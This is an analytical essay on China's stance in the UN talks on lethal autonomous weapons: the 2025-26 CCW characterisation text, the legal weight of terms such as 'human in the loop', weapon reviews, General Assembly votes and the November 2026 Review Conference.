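In its submission to the United Nations that April, China recommended 分类分级管理 ("management by category and grade"). This echoes the "tiered and categorized regulation" of the 2022 paper but refers to military AI in general. In October, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a statement calling for consensus on "working characterisations" and on the scope of regulation before states negotiate a binding treaty. In its paper for the CCW's annual meeting in November, China (2025) named its position papers on military AI and on AI ethics but not the 2022 working paper. The list was introduced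 with "such as", so the omission may not be significant.

By then the expert group was working from a much broader description. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the chair's December draft, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The weapon doesn't have to be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately or learn. The loitering munition without an abort command fits this description if it picks its own target. The version with an abort command can fit too, because an operator who only watches has not intervened.

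On 31 August 2026 the Chinese delegate broadly accepted the structure of the text. He warned that too narrow a scope would create loopholes and too wide a scope would hold back future technology. He then asked for two changes that would each have narrowed the description.

China wanted to delete a sentence from the draft under which a weapon still counts as autonomous even if people have programmed it or determined a set of potential targets. It feared that this vague wording might cover weapons that involve human intervention, such as missiles. But the next sentence already excluded weapons whose specific target a person has chosen, such as a missile fired at a particular ship. China's objection therefore makes most sense for missiles that select their own target from a category, such as tanks in a valley. Pakistan's delegate had just described a munition sent against a category of objects,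 over a wide area and for a long time, as the "paradigm case" of what the group should cover.

China also wanted the text to state that lethal autonomous weapons are designed to kill people and are capable of it. This goes further than its 2018 and 2022 papers, where lethality depended on payload and means. A munition designed to destroy radars is lethal under the earlier wording, but its manufacturer could argue that it was never designed to kill anyone. Switzerland warned that "designed to" would direct attention to a weapon's stated purpose instead of what it can do.

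China didn't get either change. According to a UN transcript of the closing day, the chair said that the characterisation depends on what a weapon can do and that the group had not adopted proposals based on design purpose. He added that a weapon is still covered if people choose only a category of targets and the system determines which objects in that category to attack. China joined the consensus on the final report, whose description of autonomous weapons is far wider than China's own 2018 definition.

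This doesn't mean China agreed to ban the weapons described. Pakistan's delegate said that the characterisation doesn't prohibit anything by itself, and that the text leaves room to include or exclude particular types later. The prohibitions are in other paragraphs. According to Nigeria's delegate, the June draft would prohibit weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently anticipate and limit, and weapons that people cannot otherwise use lawfully. Any one of these faults would be enough for a ban. The draft would therefore ban the learning weapon that kills regardless of who its victims are, even if it had a stop button, while China's 2022 list would ban it only if it had no such button.

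## Whether the Chinese terms carry legal and ethical weight

In September 2026 China accepted a description of autonomous weapons but no new duty concerning them. The other Chinese terms also leave it unclear whether any rule forbids an officer from launching a drone that nobody will supervise.

A term's weight depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Does it state a duty, or only describe an arrangement?
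2. Whom does the duty bind: the state, the armed forces, a commander or a manufacturer?
3. What follows from a breach?
4. Does the term rest on a moral reason or an operational one?

The reason for requiring a human operator affects how long the requirement will last. Better software can remove an operational reason, but not the moral reason that no machine should decide that a person dies.

| Term | Duty? | Whom it binds | After a breach | Usual reason |
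|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop (人在回路) | No, a description | Nobody | Nothing | Operational |
| Human-machine collaboration (人机协同) | No, a description | Nobody | Nothing | Operational |
| "Under human control" in Chinese statements | Yes, in form | All states, politically | Criticism | Moral and strategic |
| "Meaningful human control" in campaigners' proposals | Yes, if a treaty adopts it | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Moral and legal |
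| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" in the US directive | Yes | The Pentagon | Officials can refuse to approve the weapon | Legal and operational |
| Precaution in Additional Protocol I | Yes | States, and people who plan or decide on attacks | State liability, possibly a trial | Moral |

The English phrase "human in the loop" does not differ from the Chinese one in legal or ethical weight. Either phrase would gain legal weight if a lawmaker or commander put it into a rule. For example, an order to keep a person in the loop for every strike by a particular drone would create a duty, specify who was bound by it and expose them to punishment for breaching it.

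Public statements can bind a state without a treaty. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by announcing that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But the French statements were specific and concerned France's own conduct. When China says that relevant weapon systems "must be under human control", it is making a demand of all countries, without naming a weapon or a date. A court would very probably not treat that as a promise.

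The CCW's members, including China and the United States, also agreed on eleven guiding principles for autonomous weapons in 2019. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) calls these the only tangible result of the talks up to then and notes that they are not legally binding.

### What Chinese law makes public

Article 70 of China's National Defense Law commits the country to observe the relevant treaties it has joined. In his June article for the Lieber Institute, Gerald Mako treats this clause as the link between Chinese law and the law of armed conflict. The clause is in the National Defense Law's chapter on military relations with other countries and doesn't mention human control, so its effect on weapons depends on what the treaties require.

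China joined the Geneva Conventions in 1956 and their first two Additional Protocols in 1983. Protocol I imposes the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". This wording implies that a person plans or decides, which gives human control some indirect legal support, but it doesn't specify how close to the strike the decision must come. For example, if a commander studies the coast at dawn and releases a drone to find and strike targets there until dusk, lawyers could disagree about whether he planned one attack or many.

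Article 36 of the same protocol comes closest to a rule about design. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. To review the drone over the coast, a lawyer would need to know how often the software mistakes lorries for launchers, in what weather, and whether a commander can keep the drone away from towns. The lawyer might find the drone lawful over an empty beach but unlawful over a busy port. Article 36 doesn't require a person in the loop or oblige the state to publish the review.

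China publishes no detailed procedure for these reviews, according to Mako. He describes Western reviews as more institutionalised and more open to outside scrutiny, though not uniformly transparent or compliant. In his March article for the Lieber Institute, he adds that the other major powers also share little about the autonomous weapons they are building. The United States is not a party to Protocol I and reviews its weapons under its own policy. Outsiders can read the American procedure, but they seldom see the results for a particular weapon.

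Bode and colleagues recount that China itself doubted in a 2016 paper that such reviews are sufficient, and used this doubt to argue for a treaty. The argument is good because a state that examines its own weapons in private is judging its own case. It applies fully to China as well.

No published PLA rule resembles the US directive. Bode and colleagues found in 2023 that China had issued no publicly accessible law or other measure banning the development of autonomous weapons, and it appears to have issued none since. Mako reports that Chinese military standards and directives refer to the principles of the law of armed conflict, so the PLA has some internal rules. Outsiders don't know whether any of them requires a person to approve a strike.

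If the PLA has such a rule, Chinese criminal law could enforce it. Article 436 of the Criminal Law punishes soldiers who seriously violate the regulations on using weapons and thereby cause an accident that kills or badly injures someone. An officer who removed a mandatory approval step could go to prison if that caused such an accident. But Article 421 punishes soldiers who disobey orders in wartime and harm the operation, with death as the penalty in the worst cases. If an operator holds fire because a lorry looks civilian, the article a military court would apply depends on regulations that the PLA doesn't publish.

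China also has binding rules on exporting drones. Manufacturers must obtain government approval and certificates about the buyer and the intended use. These rules determine who may receive an armed drone but have little to do with how it attacks. Mako found little public evidence that manufacturers had built in abort functions or automated target discrimination from the start.

The American directive is public, but Bode and colleagues see its flexible standard of human judgment as a way for Washington to shape the international debate without binding its own weapons development. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. Still, publication lets outsiders notice changes. When President Trump ordered a revision, a senator could object within a week. An equivalent Chinese revision could pass without anyone outside the PLA hearing of it.

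Suppose a supervised Chinese drone destroys a timber lorry that its software mistook for a launcher, killing the driver. The operator had four seconds to press a stop button. The driver's government could accuse China of breaching its binding legal duty to take feasible precautions. An accusation that China had broken its word on human control would be much weaker, since China could reply that the operator was able to stop the drone. If the drone were American, the United States could similarly reply that the commander had exercised an appropriate level of judgment when he ordered the mission. Neither country has joined the International Criminal Court, so any trial would normally take place in the courts of the country that operated the drone.

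### "When conditions are ripe"

China says it supports a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but not yet. Mako quotes a 2024 statement that supports one "when conditions are ripe". In October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote "when the conditions are mature". Both phrases almost certainly translate 条件成熟时, since 成熟 means both "ripe" and "mature", so the different English wording doesn't indicate a change of policy.

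Chinese lawmakers use the phrase 条件成熟时 ("when conditions are ripe") in a fairly exact sense. The national legislature's five-year plans sort bills into classes. Bills in the first class are relatively ripe, and the legislature intends to consider them during its current term. Bills in the second class are to be submitted 条件成熟时, which means that drafters should keep working on them but have no deadline. By analogy, China's position on the treaty is neither a refusal nor a promise.

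China's main conditions are that states first agree on working definitions and the scope of regulation, and China itself could block that agreement under the consensus rule. In the Chinese text of its November 2025 working paper, China asks the expert group to seek substantive progress as early as possible. In the same paper, China (2025) insists on consensus and on balancing humanitarian concerns against legitimate military security needs.

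China's votes at the United Nations have been equally non-committal. The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. China abstained, while Russia and India voted against, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. The United States neither opposed it nor abstained. In the same committee, 156 states backed another draft in November 2025. China abstained again, while the United States joined Russia in voting against.

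The 2025 resolution was mild. It called on the CCW's members to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. The resolution set no date for negotiations and left the work in the CCW, which China considers the most appropriate forum. China could have voted for it without giving up its conditions. It may have abstained because it did not want the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, to set the pace of this work.

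The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The library record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists China as an additional sponsor, but the sponsor list probably belongs to another resolution, because it also includes Russia, which had voted against the draft a few weeks earlier.

The UN General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons again in 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives a total that doesn't show whether China voted in favour. Even if China did, its vote created no legal duty, because resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

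### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference that could have started treaty negotiations opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on the 21st. Magnus Løvold followed the drafting for a newsletter published by Lex International, a philanthropic group that wanted negotiations to begin. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), he traces how the proposed task for the expert group shrank.

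| When | Proposed task | Would the result bind states? |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 | Yes |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", partly to codify existing law | Probably |
| Friday night | Produce an instrument with binding and non-binding elements | In part |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" | Undecided |
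| About 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument | Undecided |

A clear majority had backed the first version, and a dozen states had wanted a deadline of one year. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". The mandate now omits the second phrase and uses "instrument" instead of "protocol", so it no longer specifies that the instrument will contain duties or be legally binding. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the experts will work through 2027 and 2028 and that states will choose between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework after the drafting is finished.

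Løvold holds Russia and the United States jointly responsible. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises a Guardian account that distinguishes more between the two. Diplomats told the newspaper that Russia was deliberately filibustering, while the American delegates were looking for a statement everyone could accept. The Americans still preferred voluntary norms and, according to the same account, proposed taking five years to work out a mandate.

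The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. There was some progress, since the group can now draft the instrument itself. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes its previous mandate, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". But the group must still draft by consensus, so the states that weakened the mandate can also weaken the text.

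China's position is harder to assess. The Guardian listed China, Iran, and European and NATO countries among the states that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol. That grouping is rough, since the same account names France and Germany among the states that resisted a binding law, although both had joined a call by 50 states on 22 October for a strict negotiating mandate (Bot Mutiny, *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks*, 2026). "Willingness" could mean that China would have voted for the protocol, or only that it would not have been the last state to object.

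Russia's objections also meant that China never had to accept or refuse a final text that contained prohibitions, so it gave up nothing by offering its support. That support may still be sincere, but it is weak evidence of what China would sign. The United States said that Presidents Xi and Trump had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons in their meetings that week, but a discussion without agreed wording places no duty on either country.

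Compared with Western policy, China's record looks mixed. The United States would largely leave each state to impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law, and Britain did not back the October call. China, at least in its statements, is closer to accepting a binding treaty than either country. But it publishes much less about its own forces than the United States does. Under China's 2022 paper, each country would also set its own measures for acceptable weapons, which is close to the American preference and to Russia's view that states should choose their own methods of control.

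### Moral reasons and strategic ones

Chinese officials give a moral reason for human control. In March 2026, Defence Ministry spokesman Jiang Bin objected to algorithms deciding life and death and warned that they could erode ethical restraints and accountability in war, as The Truth International's *Beijing raises ethical concerns over battlefield algorithms* reports. The objection about restraint would apply even if the algorithms chose the correct targets.

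Jiang also objected that a state might use AI to violate other countries' sovereignty. The two objections have appeared together since at least 2021. Presenting China's position paper that December, disarmament ambassador Li Song said that countries, "especially great powers", should exercise restraint in developing AI weapons, according to the South China Morning Post. He opposed using AI to seek absolute military superiority.

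Bode and colleagues conclude that strategic concerns come first. Many Chinese analysts saw the United States as the leader in this technology after the Gulf War of 1991 and the American drone campaigns after 2001, and a ban could hold a stronger adversary back. A government can fear American drones and also think it wrong for machines to kill people. If China took the lead in autonomous weapons, that would weaken the strategic case for a ban but not the moral one.

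Western positions don't divide neatly into moral and operational ones either. The US argument that precise autonomous weapons can spare civilians is humanitarian, yet it favours more autonomy. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). His proposal would forbid such a weapon even if it never hit a civilian. The Chinese list of five characteristics would permit many weapons that Türk wants to ban, which suggests that the moral reason in China's statements has had little influence on which weapons it would outlaw.

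### Three readings of the Chinese position

Mako argues that the language leaves room for supervised autonomy, because China would ban so few weapons and asks only for "appropriate" human involvement in the rest. He adds that commanders answer for violations under humanitarian law, but that it becomes harder to establish who was responsible when a weapon does more by itself and a person is only partly involved.

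His reading doesn't depend on the drafters' motives, which is its strength. A PLA lawyer could use their words to defend a supervised swarm whether they left the wording loose deliberately or through carelessness. However, an American lawyer could do the same under the US directive. The loose wording therefore shows what freedom China has kept for itself, but does much less to distinguish it from other military powers.

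Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, find "many shades of grey" in the Chinese understanding of human control. They attribute China's ambivalence to competing practices in the economy, science and technology, defence and diplomacy. Diplomats gain from supporting a ban, engineers and companies gain from building more capable machines, and officers want weapons that still work when the enemy jams the communications link. Work in each area gives people a different sense of how much autonomy is normal.

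This account can explain why the air force announced a contest for autonomous swarms on the day Chinese diplomats proposed a ban, without assuming that anyone lied. It also gives the terms a possible source of weight outside legal texts. Bode and colleagues argue that how armies design and operate weapons creates norms, and that decades of automated air defence have already made a reduced human role seem acceptable. By the same logic, a PLA unit that always waited for an operator's approval would give 人在回路 some practical force, even if no published rule required it.

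That explanation is weak because almost any contradiction in Chinese policy would fit it. Ellis (2026) takes the opposite view of the same contradictions in *Silver Tongued*, a master's thesis from Taiwan. Ellis compared 15 documents for international readers with 16 for domestic ones and concluded that China deliberately tailors its language to the audience as a hedge. But the Foreign Ministry and *PLA Daily* would also write differently if each were just doing its own job, so a difference between audiences doesn't by itself prove a central plan.

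Chinese diplomats have a simpler explanation, that states must agree on definitions before they accept duties. If states banned "autonomous weapons" without defining them, one government might scrap its contact mines and its missiles that choose among tanks, while another declared that it owned no autonomous weapons. The most scrupulous states would give up the most weapons, and nobody could prove that another state had broken the ban. China has reason to worry about this if it expects its rivals to interpret the ban in their own favor.

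The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, the diplomats' favourite precedent, only partly supports them. It identifies the weapon in the same article that bans it, so the negotiators settled the definition and the duty together. A definition of autonomous weapons also now exists, since 128 countries accepted the September text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report. China can still correctly say that the scope of regulation is unsettled, but it has a weaker case for citing definitions as a reason for delay than it had a year ago.

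### What would decide between them

China's terms bind it very little today. All three readings are compatible with this, but they give different reasons for the open wording. Mako sees it as serving China's military interests, Qiao-Franco and Bode attribute it to institutions with competing aims, and the diplomats see it as a stage before real rules.

The talks in 2027 and 2028 will test the diplomats' reading first. If it is right, China will probably treat the September definition as settled and submit its own draft of prohibitions, with thresholds that would affect existing weapons. If China reopens the definition or adds a new condition, Mako's reading becomes more likely. The record so far counts slightly against the diplomats' reading, because China tried to narrow the definition before accepting it. A written Chinese proposal would be better evidence than a vote, since Russia or the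 United States may again object before China has to.

Evidence for Qiao-Franco and Bode's account would have to come from inside the Chinese government or military. Records of the Foreign Ministry and the PLA arguing over a draft would support their account, while a central instruction to tell foreigners one thing and officers another would support Ellis's. Neither is likely to become public soon. A published Article 36 procedure, or a PLA rule requiring approval for certain strikes, would weaken Mako's argument, and China could release either without revealing how a weapon works.

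The best physical evidence may come from exported drones. China has supplied armed drones to dozens of countries, and a buyer could jam one over a test range and see whether it holds fire. According to Mako, remote pilots fly most of the models exported so far, so the test would be more informative with later, more autonomous models. The PLA's own version might also run different software than the exported one.
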